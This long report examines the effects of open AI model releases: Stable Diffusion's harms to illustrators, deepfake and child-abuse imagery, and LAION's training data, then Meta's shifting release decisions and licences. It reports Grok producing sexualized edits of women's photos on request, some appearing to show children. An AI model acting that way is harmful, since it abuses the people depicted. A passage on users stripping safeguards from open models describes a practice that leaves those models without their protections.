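People could already buy generated pictures before Stable Diffusion was released. OpenAI had shown DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and was admitting people from a waiting list, and Midjourney had opened a subscription service in July. Both models were closed, and both companies refused some requests. DALL-E 2 had filters against images of public figures, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022), and OpenAI also blocked words associated with hate, violence or pornography. Google had described its own generator in May but did not let outsiders use it.

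Stability released the model to researchers first, then to the public on 22 August. The licence prohibited unlawful and exploitative uses, and the download came with a filter for sexual images. But the model ran on the user's own computer, where Stability could not enforce the licence or keep the filter switched on.

Emad Mostaque, the chief executive, told The New York Times that October, "We trust people, and we trust the community". He told Sifted that OpenAI's approach was "fundamentally wrong". The following spring he told the BBC that there "shouldn't have to be a need for trust" in a company that builds open models in public, since outsiders can criticize its mistakes, Fortune (2023) reported. Outsiders can check an open model whether or not its users behave well, but trusting the community means predicting how people will behave. Mostaque made that prediction when he told The Verge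 that he expected bad uses to be a very small percentage of the total.

Stability consulted mainly people who wanted the model to exist. More than 10,000 volunteers tested it, just over 1,000 researchers had early access, and Hugging Face's legal and ethics staff helped with the release. Among those it consulted, the company named no illustrators, child-protection groups or representatives of people who might appear in fake pictures. In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, a member of Congress from Silicon Valley, urged White House officials to act against such releases and suggested export controls, which an earlier administration had used against strong encryption.

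### Who used it

A week after the release, Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the difference from DALL-E was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run the model at home, and everyone else could type descriptions into Stability's website. Mostaque told Weights & Biases that it was the first such model good, fast and cheap enough for anyone to run, and that it fitted into a two-gigabyte file. "Anyone" was an overstatement, since many laptops could not run it at a tolerable speed, but far more people could run it at home than could run BLOOM.

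Stability later told OpenUK that developers had downloaded its models more than 100 million times and that nearly 300,000 people contributed to its online community. Download counts include repeat and automated downloads, so the number of users was much smaller. In August 2023 Everypixel, a stock-image company, estimated that people had made about 15 billion pictures with AI, about 80% of them with products and programs built on Stable Diffusion. The estimate is rough and relies partly on companies' own statements. If it is anywhere near right, most users used the model through a third-party website or app.

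Tool builders gained quickly. Within weeks they had connected the model to Photoshop and to Krita, a free painting program. *Text-to-Image Generation and the Path to Truly Open AI* praised them and pointed out that many people have the imagination to make art but not the drawing skill. Users also retrained the model to draw in a particular style or reproduce a particular character. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, cite a study that found more than 100,000 such variants on one website, Civitai.

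Researchers gained access to the model's inner workings, which a closed service would not have given them. A Stanford team added a part that makes the generator follow a sketch or the outline of a photograph, which gives artists much more control over composition. Two scientists in Osaka used Stable Diffusion and brain scans to reconstruct rough versions of pictures that volunteers had been looking at.

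It is harder to say how much small studios gained, because nobody seems to have counted them. In 2023 Corridor Digital, a small studio in Los Angeles, used a retrained version of Stable Diffusion to turn footage of its own staff into a short anime-style film. Professional animators objected that the studio had trained the model on frames from someone else's film.

The best evidence on individual artists covers image generators in general. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Human Creativity, and Art* (2024), by Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee, followed more than 50,000 members of an art-sharing site. Members who adopted a generator produced 25% more work, and each view of their work was 50% more likely to earn a "favourite". Their pictures also became less novel on average. Since these members chose to adopt the tools, they may already have been more ambitious than the rest.

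### Illustrators' work and income

Clients who can generate a picture have less reason to commission one. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu examined about 1.4 million job advertisements on a large freelancing site. After image generators appeared, advertisements for image-making work fell by 17% relative to those for jobs that depend on manual skills. In a separate study of an online labour market, Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that freelancers in exposed design occupations lost both jobs and earnings, and that good past ratings did not protect them.

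The Society of Authors, a British trade union that also represents illustrators, surveyed its members in January 2024 and got about 800 replies. Of the illustrators, 26% said they had already lost work to generative AI and 37% said it had reduced the value of their work. Members who had lost work had more reason to answer, so the true shares may be lower.

Neither freelancing study isolates the effect of giving the model away. Hui and colleagues dated the arrival of image generators from DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, both closed models, and still found losses. DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion reached the public within a few months of one another, so the job advertisements cannot separate their effects either. A client who wanted a cheap book cover in late 2022 could get one from Midjourney for the price of a month's subscription, so most of the loss would probably have happened without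 Stability. The open release made substitutes even cheaper and put them inside many other products, which presumably added to the loss, though no study has measured by how much.

Openness also affected the dispute over imitating artists. By September 2022, the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, appeared in about 93,000 prompts in one public collection, compared with about 2,000 for Picasso. Midjourney's customers could imitate him too, and American artists sued Midjourney and Stability together in January 2023. But LAION's index was public, so artists could check whether it included their work, which they could not do with OpenAI's training data. A group called Spawning built a site for searching the index, and by March 2023 it had collected requests to exclude about 80 million images from the training of a later version of Stable Diffusion.

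### Models built to depict real people

Some of the variants produce realistic images of one identifiable person. Hawkins and colleagues, of the Oxford Internet Institute, call these deepfake models. They found 34,439 models on Civitai that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which people had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. One user had uploaded 975 of them. Not all of the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

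They then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, on Civitai and Hugging Face. After reading the names and descriptions by hand, they classed 2,081 as deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. They found no mention of the subjects' consent in the Hugging Face descriptions.

| Base model | Variants examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 | 7.3% |
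| Flux | 4,358 | 1,271 | 29% |

Black Forest Labs, which Rombach, Esser and others founded after leaving Stability, released Flux in August 2024. Uploads of deepfake models to Civitai jumped that month. Flux was a better open model, and it started a new wave of harm two years after Stable Diffusion's release.

These are counts of models, not images, and one download might lead to no images or to thousands. Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images themselves, for ethical reasons. The share of models used to make sexual images is also unknown. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason to avoid explicit tags.

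This evidence makes Mostaque's prediction look doubtful but does not settle the question. Deepfake models accounted for 8.5% of the downloads of the Stable Diffusion variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai. That is not a very small percentage, but people who download variants differ from the millions who use an ordinary app, and not every deepfake is abusive. Even a tiny percentage could mean a great deal of harm. If people made 12 billion pictures with Stable Diffusion, as Everypixel's estimate implies, and one in a thousand was abusive, there would be 12 million abusive pictures.

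### Sexual abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and has them removed, began monitoring AI-generated versions in early 2023. Its figures come either from examining a month of posts on a single dark-web forum or from totaling what its analysts confirm over a year from public reports and their own searches.

| Period | What the analysts examined | AI-made items they judged illegal in Britain |
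|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One forum, one month, 11,108 images assessed | 2,978 images |
| March–April 2024 | The same forum, one month, over 12,000 new images | More than 3,500 images |
| 2024 | Public reports and the analysts' searches | About 7,000, including 13 videos |
| 2025 | Public reports and the analysts' searches | 8,029, including 3,443 videos |
| January–June 2026 | Images assessed in six months | 6,310 images |

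The forum figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023) and its follow-up, *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a ‘stark vision of the future’* (2024). According to The Decoder, analysts found 20,254 AI images on the forum in the first of those months and assessed the 11,108 they judged most likely to be criminal. The illegal share of those images therefore does not apply to the whole forum.

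*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images in six months of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. But 2025 was a low year for still images, as the Internet Watch Foundation had confirmed about 7,000 in 2024. Its analysts think offenders may have switched to video in 2025, when several open video models came out. The 2026 rate is still higher than the 2024 rate. The annual totals come from the foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, which warns that they depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports.

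AI images are still a small part of the Internet Watch Foundation's work. Of the 312,030 reports it confirmed in 2025, 491 contained realistic AI imagery, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), although a single report can cover many images. AI images also harm children who were never photographed being abused, because some offenders alter ordinary pictures. In the first half of 2026, 420 British children reported faked or manipulated sexual pictures of themselves to a service that blocks such images, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the foundation's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. Not all of these pictures were made with AI.

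American figures are much larger but less informative. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports with some connection to generative AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) cautions that these are tips, not separate images or victims, and that many do not show what role AI played.

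The foundation does not count images by the model that produced them, so the share from Stable Diffusion is unknown. In 2023, its analysts found that offenders overwhelmingly preferred one open-source model, TechInformed reported. They also thought that many of the altered videos they saw in 2024 were made with free, open-source software. Open models therefore probably account for a large share of this harm, and a larger share than they do of illustrators' losses.

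### What the training data contained

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, LAION's largest index, which links to more than five billion pictures. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Its researchers compared the index with digital fingerprints of child sexual abuse images already known to the authorities, used software to find similar ones, and had child-protection organizations verify the results. They found more than 3,200 suspected images, according to Fortune (2023), and reported the links to law enforcement.

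Links to child abuse images made up less than one in a million of the links in LAION's index, and the study could not establish how much those images contributed to what the model can produce. But the images showed the abuse of real children, and the index pointed anyone who had a copy to them. LAION withdrew the index at once. In August 2024 it published a version without more than 2,000 of the links, as ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported. Neither step changed the older copies or the models that developers had already trained on them.

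Stanford's researchers could find the images because LAION had published its index. Nobody outside OpenAI or Midjourney could run the same check on those companies' data, so the absence of a similar scandal is weak evidence that their data were clean. Mostaque's claim that openness lets outsiders catch mistakes was right in this case, but they caught this one sixteen months after he released the model.

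### What closed services did

Sexual deepfakes were common before Stable Diffusion. Deeptrace, a security company, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019 and classed 96% of them as pornography. In 2020 it found that users of a single messaging-app service had made and shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. Only part of the later harm can therefore be attributed to the 2022 release.

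Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offers the clearest comparison with a closed service. Around the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began publicly asking Grok to undress women in photographs the women had posted, and it often complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over eleven days. The group estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized, and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualized images included people in swimwear and people who do not exist, so the number of illegal images would be much lower. For the same reason, the estimates are not comparable with the Internet Watch Foundation's totals.

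Grok's users didn't have to download anything or own a good computer, and the results appeared in front of the women's own followers. A closed model can do more harm in two weeks than most downloaded models do in years, if its owner allows it. But xAI could also restrict the feature after launch. It limited the feature to paying subscribers in early January and blocked more requests within a week, after regulators in several countries had opened investigations and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot. Reuters reporters who tested Grok a few weeks later still got sexualized images in most of their attempts.

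With the open model, intermediaries did much of the harm. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nudes and together drew more than 200 million visits in six months. According to his complaint, such services ran adapted open-source image models. Their customers needed no more skill than Grok's users. Companies had similarly brought encryption and free software to people who would never have installed such difficult tools themselves, but here some of the companies sold abusive images.

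The open release seems to have made the most difference for images that closed services refuse to make. Nearly all of them refuse sexual images of children, and most refuse nudes of real people. The release gave offenders a tool for making such images that no owner could switch off. It made less difference for ordinary commercial pictures, which closed services supplied anyway.

### Attempts to restrict it

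In November 2022 Stability released version 2 of Stable Diffusion, trained on data with most of the sexual images removed. Many users complained, partly because the new version was also worse at imitating artists. According to TechInformed, some offenders wrote on the dark web that it had become harder to make sexual images. But the earlier versions were still in circulation. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of one early version from Hugging Face. Other people put copies back, and around the end of that year Hawkins and colleagues found that users were downloading that version more than 3 million times a month.

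Hugging Face's rules already barred content that depicts people without their consent, but Hawkins and colleagues still found nearly 200 deepfake models there. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit the models that make them. It was stricter about children, and the researchers found no models there designed to produce realistic pictures of minors, which suggests that a site can keep out models it actively looks for.

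Payment firms had more effect on Civitai than public criticism did. In May 2025 its card payment processor dropped it over explicit AI content, and that month Civitai banned all models of real people. The largest website for deepfake pornography also closed in May, after a company it relied on withdrew its service. But the news site 404 Media reported in July that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Fewer models were publicly visible and they were harder to search for, though existing copies still worked. Hawkins and colleagues' data end in December 2024, so they cannot show whether people made fewer deepfakes after the ban.

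Legislators mostly targeted the people who make or share the images. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI fakes, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. Britain has gone further and made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce child abuse images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). AI-made abuse images of children are still legal in some EU member states.

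The foundation's 2026 count rose despite these measures, but the count can't show what would have happened without them, and much of the law is too new to judge. The foundation wants the law to require developers to test their models before release. The British government has said it will let approved organizations check whether a model can produce sexual images of children, but companies are not yet required to run such a test or share the result.

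## Does the argument decide what companies release?

Stability AI made the democratization argument when it released Stable Diffusion, but a company with purely commercial motives might have made the same argument. Following one company over several years gives a better test. If the argument decides what a company publishes, its releases should stay about equally open while its leaders keep making it. Zuckerberg made some version of the argument in 2024, 2025 and 2026, while Meta moved from open-weight models to closed ones and then part of the way back.

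### Meta's statements beside its releases

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, including a version with 405 billion parameters that it considered a match for the best closed models. In an open letter that day, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg wrote that open models would bring the benefits of AI to more people and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He also gave business reasons for the release. Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for iPhones, and he didn't want Meta to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it a standard, as they had done with Linux. Meta's business also didn't rely on selling access to models, so giving Llama away would not reduce its revenue.

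That April he had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to publishing everything and would hold a model back if its abilities made release irresponsible.

| Date | What Meta released | What its leaders said about openness |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1, open weights | Open models keep power from concentrating |
| April 2025 | Two Llama 4 models, open weights; a larger one, Behemoth, only announced | Meta aims to build the leading AI and open-source it |
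| July 2025 | No new model | Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source" |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark, closed | The Muse family will include open models |
| 5 and 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2, closed; then Muse Glimmer, open weights | Wide distribution is the basis of safety; Muse Spark 1.2 will be opened |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3, closed | Meta would not say whether it would publish the weights |
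| 12 and 15 October 2026 | Muse Wonder, closed; then Muse Spark Open, open weights | Meta will generally keep its most powerful models closed |

Llama 4 disappointed developers. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. A month later, in his "Personal Superintelligence" letter, Zuckerberg still wanted the benefits of AI shared as widely as possible but gave safety as a reason for caution about releases. He told investors the same day that some models had grown too large for most people to run, so publishing them might mainly help competitors.

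Wang's laboratory unveiled Muse Spark in April 2026. Meta kept the weights private and did not disclose the number of parameters or the training methods, according to *Life After Llama*. Zuckerberg promised the same day that the Muse family would include open models, Ars Technica reported in *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August, Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2 as a closed model and did not promise to publish its weights until five days later, according to Patience's *Meta Reopens Its Models* (2026). Meta said the weights would follow within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

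Reports then disagreed about which model Meta had opened. By October the company had also released Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that in September it would not say whether it would open that model. The model released on 15 October was called Muse Spark Open, with no version number, and some observers took it for a newer model that safety training had damaged. The Meta engineers who work on PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models, confirmed in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that it is version 1.2 with extra training to make it harder to misuse. It shares its base model, the network before the final stages of training, with version 1.3. Meta therefore kept its August promise, about nine weeks after making it and three days after launching the stronger Muse Wonder.

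Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that Wang said that week that Meta would generally not open its most powerful models "because of both safety and capabilities". She contrasts this with a podcast five weeks earlier, on which Zuckerberg called it quite dangerous for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. The two positions are partly compatible, because Zuckerberg was complaining about laboratories that keep a model entirely to themselves, and Meta did launch Muse Wonder, though without its weights. But a closed model leaves the developer in control, and the strongest models would give their owner the most power. Meta's argument for openness is therefore strongest for the models it now keeps closed.

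Meta's releases changed a great deal between 2024 and 2026 although Zuckerberg's beliefs about power changed little, so other factors must have decided which models it opened. People who study the industry have suggested several, and each implies something different about when a company will release a model and on what terms.

### Giving away what you don't sell

One commercial explanation for releasing models comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who argued in 2002 that a company earns more from its own product when the things people use alongside it are cheap. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and good AI helps it select posts and make advertisements. If other people improve a free model, Meta gets better AI for less. If this explanation is right, a company should publish models while it earns its money elsewhere and stop once it wants to sell them. Its licences should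 also restrict its direct rivals but almost no one else.

Llama fits well, since the limit on very large companies in Llama 2's licence affected only a handful of them. After the first Llama leaked, a Google engineer, Luke Sernau, wrote in an internal memo that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor". The memo leaked in May 2023. Sernau was guessing at a competitor's interests, but Zuckerberg told investors much the same thing.

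A court filing that became public in March 2025 showed that Meta took a share of the revenue that some companies earned by hosting Llama. The filing came from a lawsuit by authors, led by Richard Kadrey, over Meta's use of their books to train Llama. Zuckerberg's statement that Meta did not depend on selling access was therefore true, but it left out this revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Llama gave Meta influence while its rivals captured more of the revenue.

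Meta closed its models at about the time it decided to compete for that revenue. It sold Muse Spark 1.1 to developers at a lower price than comparable models, and Zuckerberg accused other laboratories of charging "very high margins". *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that Meta can pay for its models out of advertising, unlike companies that depend on subscriptions and paid access. But advertising money would make it easy for Meta to give the model away as well as to sell it cheaply, so it can't alone explain the choice to sell.

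This explanation fits the partial return in August less well, because Meta was still selling access to its models. Patience sees Muse Glimmer as a way to get Meta's AI onto computers the company does not control. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* says instead that Meta had "read the room" as the cost of running AI surged and companies wanted control over the models they used. Both are analysts' readings of the market, without evidence from inside Meta, but they agree that Meta opened models to reach customers it would otherwise have missed.

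Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud-computing company, fits the explanation about complements better than Meta does. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that people who use its free Qwen models need computing power, which Alibaba sells. Its most capable models, sold as Qwen-Max, have mostly stayed closed.

### Giving away what people can already get

Companies that are behind may publish their models because they have less to lose. Few customers will pay for the fourth-best model, but many developers will try it if it's free. If this explanation is right, leaders will keep their weights private, companies behind them will publish theirs, and a company will close its models as it catches up.

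OpenAI's history partly supports it. OpenAI published no weights for a new language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. The competition had changed in the meantime. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou laboratory, released R1, an open-weight model that matched OpenAI's o1 on many reasoning tests. Eleven days later a Reddit user asked Altman about publishing weights. He replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", but that not everyone at the company agreed and the issue was not its top priority.

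When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it said it wanted to make AI accessible to smaller organizations and poorer countries, and to spread "democratic AI rails" built in the United States. Casey Dvorak, who managed the research programme, gave journalists a more practical reason. She said most of the company's business customers were already using other developers' open models, and OpenAI wanted to fill that gap in its products. That gap explains the timing better than the ideals do, since OpenAI had held those since 2015. The company also limited what it gave away. The larger gpt-oss model came close to matching o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and two days later OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 as a closed model.

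Musk's xAI did something similar. It published the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, after two newer generations had replaced it.

Meta's Muse Spark doesn't easily fit the simple version of this explanation. *Life After Llama* reports that at launch the model ranked fourth on an index of general ability compiled by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Meta was behind and still kept the model closed. Being behind may make a company more willing to publish, but it doesn't oblige it to, particularly if the company expects to catch up.

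A revised version, that companies publish models no stronger than what people can already download, fits Meta better. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, ranks Muse Spark Open behind two free Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and close to a third, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. By his count, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American start-up Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western ones. Meta's release therefore gave little new capability to anyone willing to use a Chinese model. It mattered more to organizations that won't or can't use one, and Lambert finds that developers adopt Western models far more readily than Chinese models of similar size and quality.

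Some Chinese laboratories do publish their best work. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after launching it. Its price shows how strong the model was. Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text), against 87 cents for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026). The company had raised $2 billion in May and was earning at an annual rate of more than $200 million, so it was giving away a model it could sell.

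Staff at these laboratories have explained why. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that secrecy gives a company only a brief advantage when technology is changing fast, and that he relied on his team's growing skill instead. He described openness as more cultural than commercial. Justin Wong, an engineer at Moonshot, wrote after the release of Kimi K2 in July 2025 that a closed K2 would have attracted little notice. He added that volunteers had adapted the model to Apple computers within a day, which Moonshot was too small to do itself. Neither man relied mainly on the democratization argument. Their reasons apply most strongly to a small, little-known company and may weaken as it becomes famous.

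### Computing power, regulators and recruits

Running a popular model for millions of people takes many chips. A company that lacks them would have to turn customers away, so it loses less by letting others run the model. American export controls make this a plausible motive for Chinese laboratories. Liang said that the ban on advanced chips was his difficulty and that money never had been, and in February 2025 DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for several weeks because its servers were overloaded. But DeepSeek had been publishing weights since 2023, before it had many customers to turn away, so the shortage can't be why it started, though it may have given the company a reason to continue.

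A lack of chips doesn't explain American companies' choices well. Anthropic placed new limits on its heaviest users in 2025, when demand was straining its capacity, but still kept its weights private. Meta is among the world's largest buyers of computing power and has committed up to $27 billion to Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that also hosts Muse Spark Open, as Constantin notes.

If companies use releases to influence regulators, the timing of those releases and the wording that goes with them should reflect it. This fits Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay, in which he asked the American government to protect distillation, to ease the rules on training data that he said held back American developers, and not to ban foreign open models. Ars Technica contrasted this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied for help against large-scale distillation. Meta published Muse Glimmer on the same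 day as the essay, which gave it a release to point to when it asked for rules that would favour open models.

Europe's AI Act rewards openness more directly, by exempting developers of free and open models from some of the documents they would otherwise have to give regulators, unless the model is powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. Constantin observes that a company benefits from this by opening its weaker models and keeping its strongest closed. Muse Glimmer's licence should qualify, but Muse Spark Open's probably does not, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences that require large users to get separate permission. Meta would have chosen different terms for that model if it had wanted the exemption.

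Recruitment was one motive for openness, by the companies' own account. OpenAI's founders discussed it privately in 2015 and 2016. Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024 that researchers want to work on open systems and that openness helped Meta hire the best of them, and Liang hoped it would attract people to DeepSeek. Yet Meta went on its most expensive hiring spree in the summer of 2025, just as Zuckerberg was becoming more cautious about releases. Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and a company that can pay that much has less need of openness to recruit.

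### What the licences allow

Licences are useful evidence because lawyers write them to protect what the company cares about, whatever its chief executive says in public.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Companies with over 700 million monthly users | Nobody may use the outputs to improve a rival language model |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | The same | Outputs may train other models, if their names begin with "Llama" |
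| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Nobody | Copies must keep the licence notice |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Nobody | Large commercial products must display the model's name |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Nobody | Users must obey the law |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Companies that sell it as a service | Internal use stays free |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Nobody | Standard terms of the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Companies earning over $20 million a month that deploy it | Products must display "Built with Muse"; Meta's terms also cover the outputs |

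According to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a product counted as large for Kimi K2 if it had more than 100 million monthly users or earned more than $20 million a month. The newsletter Interconnected describes the change with K3 as an attempt to have both openness and revenue, and calls it understandable because the model was expensive to train and Moonshot may soon go public. The figures for Muse Spark Open come from Lambert. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions only "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free.

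The strictest commercial terms apply to large recent models. Muse Glimmer and the smaller gpt-oss model can run on a good personal computer, so there is little hosting revenue to share. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. Meta says it can run at home, but only on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, so most people will use it through an intermediary that charges them. Moonshot and Meta both want to be paid when a large intermediary sells access to their models. DeepSeek attached no such condition to R1, which was nearly as large, so R1 is the strongest counterexample to a purely commercial explanation.

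A revenue limit is compatible with the democratization argument, because activists, students and small firms can use Muse Spark Open for free while companies that already have some power pay. Meta's terms on outputs are harder to reconcile with the argument. In August Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Two months later Meta extended its licence to the outputs of Muse Spark Open, and Lambert finds it legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. Meta needed the democratization argument to persuade Washington, but had less use for it when writing its own licence.

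The licence terms may not matter much in practice. Lambert says that almost nobody complies with the rules about displaying a model's name and that no court has tested the new licence. He expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations.

### What the argument adds

Even if commercial interests explain most of the pattern, there is some evidence that the argument affects the details. A company that makes the argument in public faces consequences for breaking its word, though not always serious ones. Zuckerberg's general case for openness in 2024 did not stop Meta from closing Muse Spark, though the decision angered developers who had built on Llama. But he evidently felt he had to promise open models on the same day. Specific promises seem to bind a company more than a general philosophy does. Zuckerberg's August promise named one model and gave a rough date, and Meta kept that promise after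 it had stronger models to sell.

Zuckerberg's promise that independent directors would review each release is harder to check. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open, it reported that the model had met the thresholds of the company's own safety framework but did not mention the directors.

The argument also gives employees and outside developers a reason to work on a company's model. An engineer can take pride in giving people a tool, and Wong's volunteers probably would not have adapted Kimi K2 without pay if Moonshot had kept the weights private. Their work helps the company commercially, so its idealistic and commercial motives are hard to separate. A leader who believes in openness may also see its advantages sooner than one who does not.

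When companies make the argument to governments, they replace the powerful few with foreign companies and ordinary people with nations. Wang said in October that most of the world's AI would run on open models and that those models should be American. A week earlier, Constantin reports, Tsai had told an audience in Turin that open source was Europe's only route to independence. Both were offering Europeans protection from dependence on someone else. A downloaded model provides some protection, but its users still depend on its developer for the next version.

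The democratization argument probably has the most influence on release decisions at groups with no model to sell. EleutherAI and the BigScience volunteers published the largest models they could build because giving them away was the purpose of the work. But neither group kept up with the companies that later spent billions of dollars on their own models.

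## How do developers and the public react when a model is opened or withheld?

People who run AI models on their own computers are among the first to react when a company opens or closes a model. Many gather on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum that began with Meta's Llama and now covers open models in general. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) examined what the forum's members mean by openness and why they use open models.

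### What users of open models want

The researchers collected posts from 10 March 2023, a week after Llama leaked, to 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1. After removing bots, deleted items and one-word comments, they had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments. This was too many to read, so they used a program to sort the posts into 56 topics and chose the 23 that were relevant to their questions. They then took the most discussed posts from those 23 topics and from the posts that fitted no topic, leaving out any that dealt only with closed models or particular hardware. One researcher labelled the comments by theme and discussed the labels with the rest of the team.

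Lee and colleagues report their sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another, so it is unclear how many comments their counts cover. Their method also favours long arguments among enthusiasts, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public. The results show which reasons committed users give, but not how common those reasons are among developers generally.

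Members disagreed about what "open" means. Some required everything needed to rebuild a model, including the training data. Others argued that weights are like a program's icons, which open-source licences have never required programmers to supply, so long as users may substitute their own. By that reasoning, a model would be open source if its developer published only the code that runs it. More pragmatic members cared about what they could do with a release. Hardly anyone could afford to train a large model from scratch, so they valued the weights more than the data and code. Restrictive licences didn't bother them much either, because the commercial limits were far above anything most members would reach.

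The table lists some of the labels that Lee and colleagues used when they examined openness and adoption.

| Label | Times used | Example from the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Building tools | 219 | A program that sorts a member's news feed by interest |
| Openness as a business strategy | 94 | Meta saves money when others improve Llama |
| Sensitive data | 89 | Medical work in which patients' words must stay private |
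| Regulation | 85 | Safety rules that would leave only big companies with good data |
| Convenience against openness | 61 | Giving up during a difficult installation |
| Reliability | 24 | ChatGPT updates that broke a member's work |
| Democratization | 9 | Open models that stop OpenAI from becoming a monopoly |

The count for democratization probably understates members' concern about concentrated power, since some comments about regulation and independence also express it. But members mostly wanted power over their own computers and data. Lee and colleagues conclude that open models serve autonomy more than democratization. This emphasis on autonomy is closer to Zimmermann's case for encryption than to Zuckerberg's case for giving everyone an equally good AI lawyer.

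Some members also wanted models that refused fewer requests. They compared a heavily filtered model to a knife too dull to cut, and used unfiltered versions for horror stories and erotic role-play. These users see the ease of removing safeguards from open-weight models as a benefit, though safety researchers consider it a risk.

Members who stayed with closed models, or went back to them, complained that open ones were hard to install, less capable overall and poor at languages such as Finnish. Members disagreed about cost. One had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 in electricity, when the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run a small model nonstop at full speed for six years to pay for itself. The $20 excludes the price of the computer, so running a model at home is cheap mainly for people who already own the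 equipment. The data end in January 2025, and open models have improved considerably since then.

When someone shared an unfinished project, other members often extended it. The developer of WizardVicunaLM, an adapted version of Llama, couldn't afford to train larger versions, so other members donated the computing power for models of up to 30 billion parameters.

### Whether a release makes regulation pointless

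Several members thought that companies were publishing weights partly to get ahead of the law, because "enforcement becomes pointless" once a model is on thousands of computers. They also objected to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, which developers cannot do to downloaded copies. Legislators amended the bill to limit this requirement to copies the developer controlled, and the governor later vetoed it.

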